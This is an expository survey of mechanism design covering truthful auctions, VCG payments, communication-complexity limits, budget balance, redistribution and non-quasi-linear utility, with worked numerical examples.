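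Nisan and Ronen prove that VCG payments make an algorithm truthful essentially only if it always returns the exact best allocation within some fixed set. Truthfulness easily implies that no single agent can improve the result by changing its report. The harder step is showing that no joint change can improve it either. So if an auction with VCG payments always gives an item to the only bidder who wants it, it can be truthful only if it finds the exact best allocation.

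They also propose a compromise, the "second chance" mechanism, in which each agent submits an appeal along with its values. The appeal gives the algorithm a different input to try, so an agent who knows of a useful lie can put it in the appeal and report its values honestly. Honesty is then the agent's best strategy as far as it can tell, which is a weaker guarantee than dominance.

### Exact choice from fewer allocations

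The planner can keep the full dominant-strategy guarantee by fixing a smaller set of allocations in advance and running the VCG mechanism on that set, much as a planner can exclude alternatives from an affine maximizer. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) calls an algorithm that picks the best allocation from such a set "maximal in range". A simple example is to sell all the items as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid. With two bidders, this always achieves at least half of the maximum total value.

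For many subadditive bidders, Shahar Dobzinski, Noam Nisan and Michael Schapira added allocations that give each bidder only a few items. The simplest version either gives one bidder everything or gives each bidder at most one item, so each bidder reports m + 1 numbers. To see how well this does, call a bidder large if the best allocation gives it at least √m items, which can be true of at most √m bidders.

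- If the large bidders account for at least half of the best total, one of them accounts for at least 1/(2√m) of it, and giving that bidder everything does at least as well.
- Otherwise, the other bidders account for more than half. Each has fewer than √m items, so by subadditivity one of those items is worth at least 1/√m of its bundle. Giving each bidder that one item achieves at least 1/(2√m) of the best total.

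The ratio is therefore at most 2√m.

This fails for general valuations, because a single item may be worthless on its own, like a left shoe without the right one. Qiu and Weinberg divide the items into about log m chunks and allocate whole chunks, which leaves each bidder only about m possible bundles. Any one division may put two items that should go to different bidders in the same chunk, so the auction allows many divisions, enough that for any group of about log m items, some division puts each in a different chunk. A random list of divisions has this property with positive probability, so a suitable list exists.

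Let k be log m. In the best allocation, fewer than m/(2k) bidders receive more than 2k items. The remaining bidders fit into m/(2k) batches that each receive at most 4k items in total. One of the large bidders or one of the batches must therefore account for at least k/m of the best total. The auction can match that by giving everything to the large bidder, or by using a division that separates the batch's items. The best total is therefore at most m/log m times the auction's total, or about 100 times for 1,024 items.

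For subadditive bidders, Qiu and Weinberg reach a ratio of about √(m/log m) by dividing the items into buckets and then each bucket into chunks. A bidder may receive several chunks but only from one bucket, which keeps the number of possible bundles small. With eight items in the buckets {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}, one bidder could get {1, 2} and {3, 4} while a second gets {5, 7} and a third gets {6, 8}, but no bidder could get {1, 2} together with {5, 6}.

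No known practical, deterministic truthful auction achieves better ratios than these. Qiu and Weinberg also prove that, up to constant factors, no practical maximal-in-range auction can beat m/log m for general valuations or √m/log m for submodular ones. This is because any set of allocations rich enough to do better contains a hard communication problem, which the auction would have to solve to find the exact best allocation in the set. Affine maximizers are no better, because dropping the weights and fixed numbers never worsens the worst-case ratio over these classes.

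### Posted prices

Randomized auctions can do much better. The main tool is a posted-price auction, in which bidders arrive one at a time and each buys its favourite bundle of the remaining items at fixed prices. This auction is truthful by the taxation principle, but in general it is not an affine maximizer.

It is hard to choose good prices without knowing the valuations. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples*, look for random prices at which each item sells about half the time. A sold item brings in its price. An unsold item was available to the bidder who would have had it in the best allocation, so that bidder must have found something about as good. If the auctioneer can draw a few sample valuations from the bidders' distributions, the resulting auction has a ratio as close to 2 as desired. With a fixed order of arrival, no auction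 can achieve a ratio better than 2, even with one item and honest bidders.

Without any samples, Rubinstein and Singla's universally truthful auction of m items to XOS bidders has an approximation ratio of order log log m. The previous best was (log log m)², and work two decades earlier had started from √m. For a million items, log log m is about 4, while √(m/log m) is about 224. For general valuations, randomised truthful auctions achieve a ratio of √m. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* notes that this is the best possible even with honest bidders.

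### When bidders can react to one another

An auction with several rounds can reduce communication because bidders answer only the questions that earlier answers make relevant. But later bidders can then react to what earlier ones said, so truthfulness can mean two different things. Most of this literature calls a protocol truthful if following it is best for each bidder when the others also follow it, whatever their valuations. Economists call this an ex-post equilibrium. In a dominant-strategy protocol, following it must be best for each bidder whatever the others do.

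*On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak, 2022) gives an example in which two bidders compete for a painting in a second-price auction. Bidder 1 values the painting at 10 and bids publicly before bidder 2. Bidder 2 plans to bid 9 if bidder 1 bids exactly 10, and 0 otherwise. If bidder 1 bids 10, it wins, pays 9 and gains 1. If it bids 11, it wins, pays nothing and gains 10. Honest bidding is therefore not a dominant strategy. The protocol is still truthful in the weaker sense that honest bidding is best for each bidder if the other bids its own value regardless of what it has seen. If both submitted sealed bids at the same time, bidder 2 could not react to bidder 1's bid, and the two notions would coincide.

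By the revelation principle, any rule with a truthful protocol also has a dominant-strategy one, in which bidders simultaneously report their whole valuations. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* that requiring dominant strategies can increase communication exponentially, the largest increase possible.

They also found that working out the payments can take exponentially more communication than making the choice. In their example, Bob holds a string of n bits and does not care which of n + 1 alternatives wins. Alice cares about only two neighbouring alternatives, i and i + 1, and the choice between them depends on her type and Bob's ith bit. Alice can announce her type and Bob the result, using only about log n bits. But truthfulness requires the price of alternative i + 1 to exceed that of i by almost exactly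 2^i if Bob's ith bit is 1, and by almost nothing if it is 0. Adding up these gaps gives a number whose binary digits are Bob's whole string, so communicating the payments takes on the order of n bits. VCG payments need much less communication, since the auctioneer only has to find the best allocation once with everybody and once without each bidder.

Dobzinski and colleagues showed that requiring dominant strategies also increases communication in ordinary auctions. Suppose Alice and Bob compete for m identical items, and each further item is worth less to them than the last. A binary search finds the division at which the next item is worth the same to both. This takes very little communication, and VCG payments make it truthful. But Bob's payment depends on Alice's values. If her first message leaves two different payments possible, she could adopt a strategy that makes Bob pay the higher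 one after his honest message and the lower one after some other message. To prevent this, her first message must reveal nearly her whole valuation. Finding the exact best division in dominant strategies therefore takes on the order of m log m bits, although coming within any fixed percentage of it still takes little communication.

For gross substitutes, an exact dominant-strategy protocol needs exponential communication. For general valuations, Dobzinski and colleagues proved that practical deterministic dominant-strategy auctions cannot achieve an approximation ratio much better than m, although randomised ones achieve √m. They left open whether practical deterministic dominant-strategy auctions could approximate the best total value for gross substitutes.

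### How much dominant strategies cost

Qiu (2026), in *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited*, answered that question in October: they cannot do so well. The result covers deterministic dominant-strategy auctions in which honest bidders never lose money and the auctioneer never pays them. If such an auction uses 2^γ bits, its ratio is at least of the following order:

- m/γ for general valuations, which Qiu and Weinberg's auction matches;
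- (m/γ)^(1/5) for XOS valuations;
- (m/γ)^(1/7) for gross substitutes.

Practical communication corresponds to γ of about log m. The table compares the resulting limits with the best known ratios, ignoring constant factors where the ratio grows with m.

| Valuations | Honest bidders | Best known deterministic truthful auction | Limit for deterministic dominant-strategy auctions | Best known randomised truthful auction |
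|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | √m | m/log m | m/log m | √m |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(m/log m) | (m/log m)^(1/5) | a power of log log m |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(m/log m) | (m/log m)^(1/5) | log log m |
| Submodular | under 1.58 | √(m/log m) | (m/log m)^(1/7) | log log m |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | (m/log m)^(1/7) | 1 |

The contrast is sharpest in the last row, for gross substitutes. The VCG mechanism finds the best allocation if bidders can count on each other to follow the protocol, but without that assurance no practical deterministic auction guarantees any constant fraction of the best allocation's value.

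Like Dobzinski and colleagues, Qiu shows that a good dominant-strategy auction would yield a good one-round algorithm for a problem that no such algorithm can solve. In this problem, bidders come in groups, and everyone in a group has the same exponentially long list of bundles. For each bundle on the list, one randomly chosen member of the group has a high value and the others have low values. Only one bundle on each group's list matters, the one made up of items that the group does not have to share with other groups. The auctioneer knows which bundle this is, but the bidders do not. A short message cannot describe a bidder's values for the whole list, so the auctioneer can do little better than guess which member should get the bundle.

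To turn the auction into a one-round algorithm, Qiu adds a special item. For general valuations, the bundle of all items serves this purpose. Suppose Carol's first message reveals something about her type, while Dan's would be the same whether he wanted the special item a little or a lot. Dan could then wait for Carol's message and compete for the special item only if she had been honest. Carol would regret her honesty, so honesty would not be a dominant strategy for her. Dan's first message must therefore change once his value for the special item passes some threshold.

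At that threshold, two almost identical types of Dan send different messages. The other bidders could respond more favorably to the wrong message, which would give Dan a reason to send it. To prevent this, the auction must guarantee Dan nearly as much after his honest message as he could get by sending the other one, however the others behave. The auctioneer can work out these guarantees from everyone's first messages and use them to decide who should get each group's bundle.

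One gap remains, because a bidder could value a bundle highly but pay nearly that much for it, leaving almost no utility. Qiu therefore doubles a few randomly chosen high values. A short message is unlikely to rule out that the bundle that matters is among those doubled. A bidder with the doubled value could imitate one with the original value, and would then pay at most the original value. So the auction must leave the doubled type with substantial utility, which makes its guarantee large enough to reveal the right bidder.

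The proof needs many bidders. With two submodular bidders, Qiu gives a practical randomised auction with a ratio of (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. Before this, nobody had beaten the ratio of 2 from selling everything as one bundle, even under the weaker notion of truthfulness. The auction hands out some items at random. For each remaining item, both bidders report how much it would add to their value, and the one who reports more may buy it at the price the other reported. Each then buys its favourite bundle from the items open to it. The sale works well when values are nearly additive across items, and the random allocation achieves more than half the optimal welfare when they are not. A ratio of 1.0001 would take exponential communication, even for a subclass of gross substitutes.

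### The open gap for truthful auctions

Much less is clear about deterministic auctions that are truthful only in the weaker sense. *Separating the Communication Complexity of Truthful and Non-Truthful Combinatorial Auctions* (Assadi, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2020) gives the first case in which such auctions do worse than algorithms that can rely on honest bidders. For two XOS bidders, practical algorithms reach a ratio of 4/3 ≈ 1.333 if bidders are honest, but no practical deterministic truthful auction can beat 240/179 ≈ 1.341. The proof uses a theorem of Dobzinski's about the price lists an auction can offer, which implies that, with two such bidders, one round of messages can do as well as any practical truthful auction. Assadi and colleagues then show that one round cannot beat 240/179.

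That theorem does not extend to three bidders. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* handles three bidders by studying one bidder's price list directly. Two bidders are subadditive, and the third is single-minded, meaning it wants only one particular bundle. Let c be the highest total value the two subadditive bidders could get from all the items, and let p be the third bidder's price for its bundle.

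If the third bidder values the bundle at just above p, it buys. The remaining items may be nearly worthless to the others, so the total may be only p when c was possible. If its value is just below p, it does not buy, and the other two can get only about c/2 with practical communication, although the best total may be c + p. The auction therefore achieves at most the smaller of p/c and (c/2)/(c + p) of the best total. The best price is about 0.366c, which gives a ratio of best total to achieved total of 1 + √3 ≈ 2.73, while honest bidders can reach 2.

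The bound of 2.73 no longer separates truthful auctions from auctions with honest bidders when there are many bidders. Qiu, Weinberg and Zhang (2025), in *The Communication Complexity of Combinatorial Auctions with Additional Succinct Bidders*, proved that with many subadditive and single-minded bidders, no auction with practical communication can beat a ratio of 3, even if the bidders are honest.

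For general valuations, the best known deterministic truthful auction with a practical amount of communication has a ratio of m/log m, while √m is achievable if bidders are honest. Nobody has proved that such an auction must do worse than √m, but many researchers suspect that maximal-in-range auctions are the best possible. Qiu points out that such an auction could beat m/log m only if it does not use dominant strategies, is not maximal in range, asks bidders for more than the values of particular bundles, and takes an impractical amount of computing time.

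## Where the payments go: balanced budgets and voluntary participation

An auctioneer keeps what the bidders pay, but a group making its own decision has nobody to keep the money. In the running example, the VCG mechanism picks b, which is worth 18 to the three agents, and collects 5 from agent 1. If the 5 leaves the group, the agents end up with a total of 13, less than the 17 they would have had by agreeing on c and paying nothing.

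Sharing the 5 equally does not work, because agents 2 and 3 would then gain from raising agent 1's payment. Suppose agent 2 reports 8.9 for c instead of 8. Alternative b still wins, by 18 to 17.9, and agent 2 still pays nothing. But agent 1 now pays 17.9 − 12 = 5.9, the apparent loss to the others, so each agent's share rises from 1.67 to 1.97.

Economists therefore ask which further conditions a truthful mechanism can meet. A mechanism has a balanced budget if the payments always add up to zero. A weaker condition is that the mechanism never needs an outside subsidy, though money may leave the group. Participation is voluntary, or "individually rational", if no honest agent ever ends up worse off than without the mechanism.

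### Why efficient payments cannot balance

In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved that, if agents may have any values, no truthful mechanism can always choose the alternative with the greatest total value and also balance its budget. The proof for two agents is short. On the unrestricted domain, only Groves payments implement the greatest-total rule. Let W(v_1, v_2) be the greatest total value. Each agent receives the other's value for the chosen alternative, and these two values add up to W, so

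p_1 + p_2 = h_1(v_2) + h_2(v_1) − W(v_1, v_2).

The budget therefore balances only if W is the sum of a function of v_1 and a function of v_2.

Suppose the group can build a bridge or do nothing, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both agents. If each agent values the bridge at +1 or −1, the values of W are:

| | Agent 2: +1 | Agent 2: −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1: −1 | 0 | 0 |

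If W were such a sum, changing agent 1's value from −1 to +1 would raise W by the same amount in both columns. But the change raises W by 2 in one column and by 0 in the other, so no Groves payments balance the budget.

Although the proof uses only four profiles, it also depends on the types in between. If the planner knew that each value was either +1 or −1, it could build the bridge only when both agents wanted it and charge nobody, and neither agent would have a reason to lie. When all the values in between are also possible, the domain is connected and the planner has less freedom in choosing payments.

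With n agents, the payments add up to Σ_i h_i(v_−i) − (n − 1)W(v), so a balanced budget would require W to be a sum of n functions, each of which ignores one agent. Suppose each agent values the bridge at either 1 or −(n − 1). Then W is n if everybody values the bridge at 1, and 0 otherwise. If we add up W over all these profiles, with a minus sign whenever an odd number of agents have the negative value, the total is n. The same total for a function that ignores agent i is zero, because any two profiles that differ only in agent i's value cancel. W therefore cannot be a sum of such functions.

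### Adding voluntary participation

If money may leave the group, the VCG mechanism is enough, since no agent's payment is ever negative. However, it can leave an agent worse off than under the status quo. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (Nakamura, 2026) gives the example of two neighbours choosing how to settle a boundary dispute. The status quo is to leave the dispute unresolved, which is worth 0 to both. Suppose a settlement is worth 3 to one neighbour and −1 to the other. VCG picks the settlement and charges the first neighbour 1 but pays the second nothing, so the second loses 1.

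Green and Laffont also showed that a truthful mechanism that always chooses the alternative with the greatest total value cannot avoid such losses without a subsidy. Under Groves payments, agent i's utility is W(v) − h_i(v_−i). Whatever the others' values, agent i might dislike every change so much that the group keeps the status quo and W is 0. Agent i's utility would then be −h_i(v_−i), so voluntary participation requires that h_i(v_−i) is never positive. Every agent then gets at least W at every profile, so the n agents together get at least nW. The chosen alternative creates only W, so an outsider must contribute at least (n − 1)W. In the boundary dispute, each neighbour would have to end up with at least 2, although the settlement creates only 2 in total.

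Requiring an exactly balanced budget as well makes the problem harder. It becomes easier if honesty has to be each agent's best choice only on average, not in every case. Mechanisms published in 1979 by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and by Kenneth Arrow, then achieve both the greatest total value and a balanced budget (Nath and Sandholm 2016, *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*). But the planner and the agents must know how likely different values are, and some agents may still lose by taking part.

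With dominant strategies, a planner can meet the budget and participation conditions by giving up the rule of choosing the alternative with the greatest total value, though the loss is sometimes large. For their continuous public good, Laffont and Maskin found only one rule that agents would join voluntarily and that needs no subsidy: choose the lowest of the agents' ideal levels. Everybody gains as the level rises from zero to that point, so no money has to change hands. If the budget must balance exactly and the rule must treat agents alike, the planner can only choose an ideal level by its rank among the agents' ideal levels, such as the lowest or the median.

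### Returning part of the surplus

When a group shares out things that nobody dislikes, participation in VCG is voluntary, and the remaining problem is the money it collects. A planner can return some of this money without affecting incentives, provided each agent's share does not depend on its own report. In *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006), Cavallo proposed calculating, for each of the n agents, the smallest total VCG could collect given the others' reports, and returning 1/n of that amount to the agent. No share exceeds 1/n of the true total, so the planner never runs a deficit.

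Suppose four housemates value the use of a shared car on Friday night at 10, 8, 5 and 4. VCG gives the car to the first, who pays 8. Each housemate then gets back a quarter of the smallest total payment that could result from any report they might make, given the others' values. This smallest total is the second-highest value among the other three. It is 5 for the first two housemates, who get back 1.25 each, and 8 for the last two, who get back 2 each, so the group recovers 6.5 of the 8. In general, with n people, the amount lost is 2/n times the difference between the second- and third-highest values, and this loss shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

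A formula in Moulin's *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus* (2007) is a counterexample to Cavallo's claim that no other efficient, truthful, voluntary, anonymous and deficit-free mechanism ever leaves the agents with more. With four people, it returns to each person two sevenths of the second-highest value among the others minus one seventh of the third-highest. If the values are 10, 8, 0 and 0, it returns about 4.57 in total of the 8 collected, while Cavallo's formula returns 4. If they are 10, 8, 5 and 4, it returns 5, while Cavallo's returns 6.5. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) proves a weaker result, which implies that no efficient, truthful, deficit-free mechanism does at least as well as Cavallo's formula at every profile and better at some.

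Moulin chose the formula to minimise the worst-case loss, measured as the money that leaves the group divided by the greatest total value. For one object, that loss is

(n − 1)/(2^(n−1) − 1).

With four people this loss is 3/7. With ten it is less than 2%, whereas Cavallo's formula can lose up to 20%. *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions* (Guo and Conitzer, 2009) independently arrived at the same mechanism by maximising the share of the payments returned to the people. Moulin objects to that measure because the payments can be tiny compared with the value of the objects.

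Requiring voluntary participation does not increase the worst-case loss if there is only one object, but it can increase it greatly if there are more. Suppose three housemates share two parking spaces. VCG charges each winner the lowest of the three values, so if everybody values a space at 10, the winners pay 20 in total and the whole benefit leaves the group. Moulin proved that no voluntary mechanism that always gives the spaces to those who value them most has a better worst case. If participation need not be voluntary, the planner can also give each housemate three fifths of the lower of the other two values minus one fifth of the higher, which limits the loss to 2/5 of the total benefit. But if the values are 10, 0 and 0, the two housemates who have no use for a space must each pay 2.

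If more than half of the agents get an object and that proportion stays fixed as the group grows, the worst-case loss of any voluntary mechanism of this kind stays above some fixed percentage, while the loss without voluntary participation falls to zero exponentially fast.

#### Public decisions

For public decisions, the smallest total that VCG could collect is often zero. Suppose the agents in the running example may have any non-negative values. Given the reports of agents 1 and 3, agent 2 might have valued b at 100, and then nobody would have paid anything. Likewise, nobody would have paid if agent 1 had valued c at 100, or if agent 3 had valued b at 100. Cavallo's formula therefore returns none of the 5 collected. Cavallo argues that no redistribution is possible when valuations are unconstrained.

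More is possible if values are bounded and participation need not be voluntary. *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) studies a project that costs 1 and that each of n agents values at some amount between 0 and 1. If the agents do not build it, each keeps 1/n. The greatest possible total is therefore the larger of 1 and the sum of the agents' values. With three agents, the best mechanism guarantees two thirds of this total after payments. Whether the guarantee could approach the whole total in large groups had been an open question since 2012.

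The planner could balance the budget exactly if it could use 1 − s to set each agent's payment. But that amount depends on the agent's own report. Guo's mechanism estimates it by replacing the agent's report with each of the other agents' reports in turn and averaging the results. It then estimates the error in the same way, then the error of that estimate, and so on. After m rounds, the remaining error is at most about the average report divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. Each agent also pays a surcharge, based on the others' reports, that is large enough to prevent a deficit.

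Guo proves that the guaranteed share of the greatest total approaches 1 as n grows, using complex analysis, which is rare in mechanism design. But convergence is extremely slow, with a loss of order 1/log log n. With a million agents, about ten rounds are best, and the proof's bound still allows a loss of roughly 70%. For a group of that size, an earlier mechanism of Guo's has a better proven guarantee, a share of (n + 1)/(2n).

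### Ignoring one agent's values

A planner who must balance the budget exactly can choose an agent in advance, ignore its values, run VCG among the others and give that agent whatever they pay. Nath and Sandholm call this agent a sink. Its report affects neither the chosen alternative nor the payments, so it cannot gain by lying.

In the running example, let agent 3 be the sink. The other two agents together value a at 10, b at 13 and c at 8, so b wins. Agent 1 pays 1 and agent 2 pays 4. Agent 3 receives the 5, so the group keeps the full 18. If agent 1 were the sink, c would win with 17 against 12 for b, and nobody would pay anything. The group would lose 1 by choosing c over b, compared with 5 under VCG.

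Suppose each agent's values can lie anywhere in an open interval of width M. Nath and Sandholm prove that every deterministic, truthful mechanism that balances its budget and is neutral between the alternatives then has a sink. By Mishra and Sen's theorem, such a mechanism maximises a weighted sum of values. An agent with zero weight is a sink, so it remains to show that the weights cannot all be positive.

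For two agents, suppose both weights are positive. Fix agent 2's report and take two types of agent 1, one that makes the rule pick a and one that makes it pick b. The payments must add up to zero in both cases. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

(w_2/w_1)(v_2(a) − v_2(b)) = an amount that depends only on agent 1's two types.

If agent 2's value for *a* rises by too little to change either choice, the left side changes but the right side does not, so the budget cannot balance at both profiles.

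Like Mishra and Sen's theorem, this one requires at least three alternatives. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority voting without payments is truthful, neutral and budget-balanced, and no voter is a sink.

Ignoring one agent lowers the group's total value by at most M, because the chosen alternative is the best one for everyone else. Two sinks could lower it by 2M, and unequal weights among the other agents also make the worst case worse. The best mechanism of this kind therefore has a single sink and equal weights for the rest. Its worst-case loss is 1/n of nM, the largest possible difference between the group's total values for two alternatives. With unrestricted values, a planner who accepts both some inefficiency and some lost money cannot make the combined loss fall faster than 1/n as the group grows.

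When there are two alternatives, choosing the sink by lottery halves the worst-case expected loss (approximately, if n is odd). A lottery does not reduce this loss when there are more alternatives than agents, even if its probabilities depend on the reports. Nath and Sandholm also tested random sinks on people's ratings of films and jokes, in groups of 10 to 210 people. The average loss was 5 to nearly 100 times smaller than the worst case.

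When a group shares out p objects, giving up some efficiency can also waste less than burning money. Moulin describes a mechanism that gives one agent an object, auctions the other p − 1 objects among the remaining agents, and gives the first agent the proceeds. The budget always balances, and the worst-case loss is 1/p of the greatest possible total value. With 100 agents and 50 objects, this is 2%, whereas the best mechanism that always allocates the objects efficiently can burn about 8%, even when participation need not be voluntary.

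### How much outside information would be enough

Nakamura keeps all the conditions and asks how much someone outside the group would have to know for the planner to meet them. Agents can have any values for the alternatives, except that the status quo is worth 0 to everyone. Before the agents report, a mediator gives the planner a positive number r, and the planner uses the mechanism designed for that r. In a boundary dispute, for example, the mediator might estimate r from land records and crop yields.

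The mechanism is an affine maximizer with equal weights that adds a constant, (n − 1)r/n, only to the status quo. If the status quo wins, no money changes hands. If another alternative wins, each agent receives the others' total value for it, minus (n − 1)r/n. Each agent then ends up with W − (n − 1)r/n, where W is the greatest total gain over the status quo. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy whatever number the mediator uses.

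For the settlement worth 3 to one neighbour and −1 to the other, W is 2. Different values of r lead to these results:

| r | Choice | Each neighbour's utility | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | settlement | 1.25 | subsidy of 0.5 |
| 2 | settlement | 1 | balanced |
| 3 | settlement | 0.5 | 1 leaves the group |
| 4 | settlement | 0 | 2 leaves the group |
| 5 | status quo | 0 | balanced |

The mechanism therefore makes the right choice, harms nobody and needs no subsidy as long as W is zero or lies between (n − 1)r/n and r. With two agents, the mediator only has to know that the gain is between r/2 and r, but with ten, the mediator has to know that it is between 0.9r and r.

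#### Why less information is not enough

Nakamura describes the mediator's information as a "domain cover", a family of sets of profiles that together include every possible profile. The mediator must name one set that contains the true profile. In the "interval cover", the set for r contains every profile at which W is zero or lies between (n − 1)r/n and r. One cover is strictly coarser than another if every set in the second is a subset of some set in the first, and at least one is a proper subset. The mediator needs less information to name a set from a coarser cover.

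No cover strictly coarser than the interval cover is enough, whatever mechanisms the planner uses. Within the set for r, Groves payments make each agent's utility equal to W minus an amount that does not depend on its own report. So as a change in agent i's values raises W from (n − 1)r/n to r, agent i's utility rises by r/n. Voluntary participation requires that utility to be at least zero when W = (n − 1)r/n, so it is at least r/n when W = r. The n agents cannot share more than r at that point without a subsidy, so each gets exactly r/n. This fixes each agent's utility at W − (n − 1)r/n throughout the set.

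Suppose a larger set also contained a profile with a different positive gain q. The same formula would give each agent a utility of q − (n − 1)r/n. If q were below (n − 1)r/n, this utility would be negative and participation would not be voluntary. If q were above r, each agent would get more than q/n, and the mechanism would need a subsidy.

An exactly balanced budget requires each agent to get W/n, and W − (n − 1)r/n equals W/n only when W = r. The mediator must therefore state the exact gain whenever it is positive. Nakamura calls the corresponding family of sets the "surplus-level cover" and proves that, with at least three alternatives, no strictly coarser cover is enough. The interval cover is strictly coarser, so resolving the conflict with a balanced budget takes more information than resolving the conflict with a ban on subsidies.

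#### Where Roberts' theorem enters

The argument for the interval cover moves W up and down within one set, which is impossible when W must equal r exactly. Nakamura therefore uses Roberts' theorem instead, in the version by Carbajal and colleagues. The mediator's number r limits which profiles can occur, but it does not limit any single agent's type, because the others' values can always make W equal r. The mechanism must therefore accept any list of values from each agent, and honesty must be optimal whatever the others report. By Roberts' theorem, a mechanism that can return at least three alternatives is then an affine maximizer, even at profiles that cannot occur for that r.

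The weights are all equal because the rule must choose the greatest total when W = r. Suppose agent 1 had a smaller weight than agent 2. Let every change from the status quo be worth β to agent 1, r − β to agent 2 and nothing to anybody else. The total gain is still r, but as β grows, the weighted sum falls without limit, so the rule eventually chooses the status quo and violates the requirement. A similar argument shows that all alternatives other than the status quo have the same fixed number.

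It remains to find α, the status quo's advantage. At profiles with no gain, voluntary participation and a balanced budget together require every payment to be zero. These zero payments determine the remaining part of each agent's payment, so when W = r the agents receive (n − 1)r − nα in total. The budget balances only if α = (n − 1)r/n, which gives the mechanism in the table.

Nakamura's results do not rule out that information about something other than the size of the gain would also be enough, since there may be several covers that cannot be coarsened. They also assume that the mediator acts in good faith. The agents' reports show afterwards whether r was right, but a mediator who fears a deficit has a reason to choose a large r. A large r leaves the agents with less money, and if it is too large, they stay with the status quo even though a better alternative exists.

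## Utility that is not linear in money and values that depend on others' information

All the positive results so far assume that an agent's utility is its value for the chosen alternative minus its payment, and that this value depends only on the agent's own information. Neither assumption is safe, because agents have limited budgets and a patent licence's value to one firm may depend on costs that only its rivals know.

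### When the worth of money changes

Ma and colleagues list budget limits, lack of ready cash, wealth effects and risk aversion among the reasons utility may not be quasi-linear.

In the running example, the VCG mechanism picks b, which agent 1 values at 6, and charges the agent 5. If agent 1 has only 4 to spend, an honest report leads to a payment it cannot make. If it instead reports a value of 4 for b, the total for b falls to 16, c wins with 17, and agent 1 pays nothing.

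A milder departure has the same effect. Suppose agent 1 must borrow anything it pays beyond 3, and each unit it borrows lowers its utility by 2. A payment of 5 then lowers its utility by 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. Honest reporting gives agent 1 a utility of 6 − 7 = −1, and the lie gives it 0.

### Willingness to pay in place of value

Ma and colleagues replace values with willingness to pay. An agent's willingness to pay for an alternative is the payment at which it is as well off as if it got its worst alternative for free. The borrower in the example is willing to pay 6.5 for a, 4.5 for b and 0 for c.

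The mechanisms considered here are deterministic and truthful, can return every alternative, never pay the agents, and never leave an honest agent worse off than if it got its worst alternative for free. If agents may have any willingness to pay, no price an agent faces can be negative, since some type would then choose that alternative and receive money. At least one price must also be zero, since otherwise an agent willing to pay very little would be worse off than that guarantee allows, whatever it chose.

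An agent's type is parallel if the extra amount the agent would pay for one alternative over another is the same at every payment from zero up to the agent's willingness to pay. Facing prices of the kind just described, a parallel agent prefers the alternative that maximizes its willingness to pay minus the price. Weak monotonicity therefore holds with willingness to pay in place of value.

The proof of Roberts' theorem then works almost unchanged, because it uses only differences between alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives and agents can have any willingness to pay, every mechanism that meets the conditions picks the alternative with the highest weighted sum of willingness to pay plus a fixed number for that alternative. Weighted VCG payments, calculated from willingness to pay, implement all such rules.

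Agent 1 with a budget of 12 is parallel because it would never want to pay more than 10 for anything. With only two alternatives, every type is parallel. The borrower is not parallel. It would pay up to 3.5 for a when b is free, but when b costs 4 it would pay at most 6 for a, which is only 2 more than the price of b.

### How dictatorship returns

Suppose there are at least three alternatives and each agent's domain includes parallel types with every possible willingness to pay. Ma and colleagues prove that if all agents, or all but one, might also have even one type that is not parallel, the only mechanisms meeting their conditions are fixed-price dictatorships.

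An example with two equally weighted agents shows why. Agent 2 has quasi-linear utility, and agent 1 either has quasi-linear utility or is the borrower. Agent 1's prices must be the VCG prices if it is quasi-linear. Because these prices depend only on agent 2's report, the borrower must face them too. Each cell lists amounts for a, b and c.

| Agent 2's values | Agent 1's prices | The borrower's utility | Choice |
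|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 7, 6, −3 | a |
| 0, 2.5, 6.5 | 6.5, 4, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | b |

In the top row, agent 2 accepts a only if b costs it at least 3 more than a. In the bottom row, it accepts b only if b costs it at most 2.5 more than a. Agent 1's report is the same in both rows, so agent 2's prices must be the same too, and no prices satisfy both conditions. Avoiding this conflict requires giving one agent all the weight.

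Nearly all of the theorem's conditions are necessary. If two agents are certain to have parallel types, the planner can run a weighted VCG mechanism for those two and ignore everyone else. Dropping the participation condition can also make truthfulness possible. In one domain where an agent has a single non-parallel type, Ma and colleagues restore truthfulness by adding a fixed charge of 1 to that agent's VCG payment.

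Their other impossibility result does not need the conditions on participation and subsidies. Suppose each agent's utility for an alternative falls at one of two constant rates as its payment rises, and any combination of values and rates is possible. Then every deterministic truthful mechanism that can choose at least three alternatives is a fixed-price dictatorship. This holds even if the planner knows the two possible rates and they are very close together.

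These results concern exact dominance. If a unit of money costs an agent 1 unit of utility under some alternatives and 1.01 under others, the VCG mechanism is no longer truthful, but the agent can gain at most 1% of its payment by lying. Slight departures from quasi-linearity therefore matter much less if the planner can tolerate small incentives to lie.

Positive results are also possible in auctions, because bidders do not care what others receive. When each buyer wants at most one item, charging the lowest prices at which supply meets demand is truthful for any utility that falls with the payment. For more general problems, Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa proved counterparts of the taxation principle and of the near-uniqueness of payments without assuming quasi-linearity. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) lists work that uses monotonicity conditions to characterise truthful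 mechanisms on domains without quasi-linearity.

### Quasi-linear preferences in disguise

Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, argues that parallel types are nearly quasi-linear. The utility (v(a) − z)³ for getting a and paying z is not linear in z, but it ranks all outcomes exactly as v(a) − z does, and only the ranking affects an agent's choices. A parallel type likewise ranks outcomes as some quasi-linear function does, at least among outcomes where the payment is not negative and the agent is no worse off than if it got its worst alternative for free.

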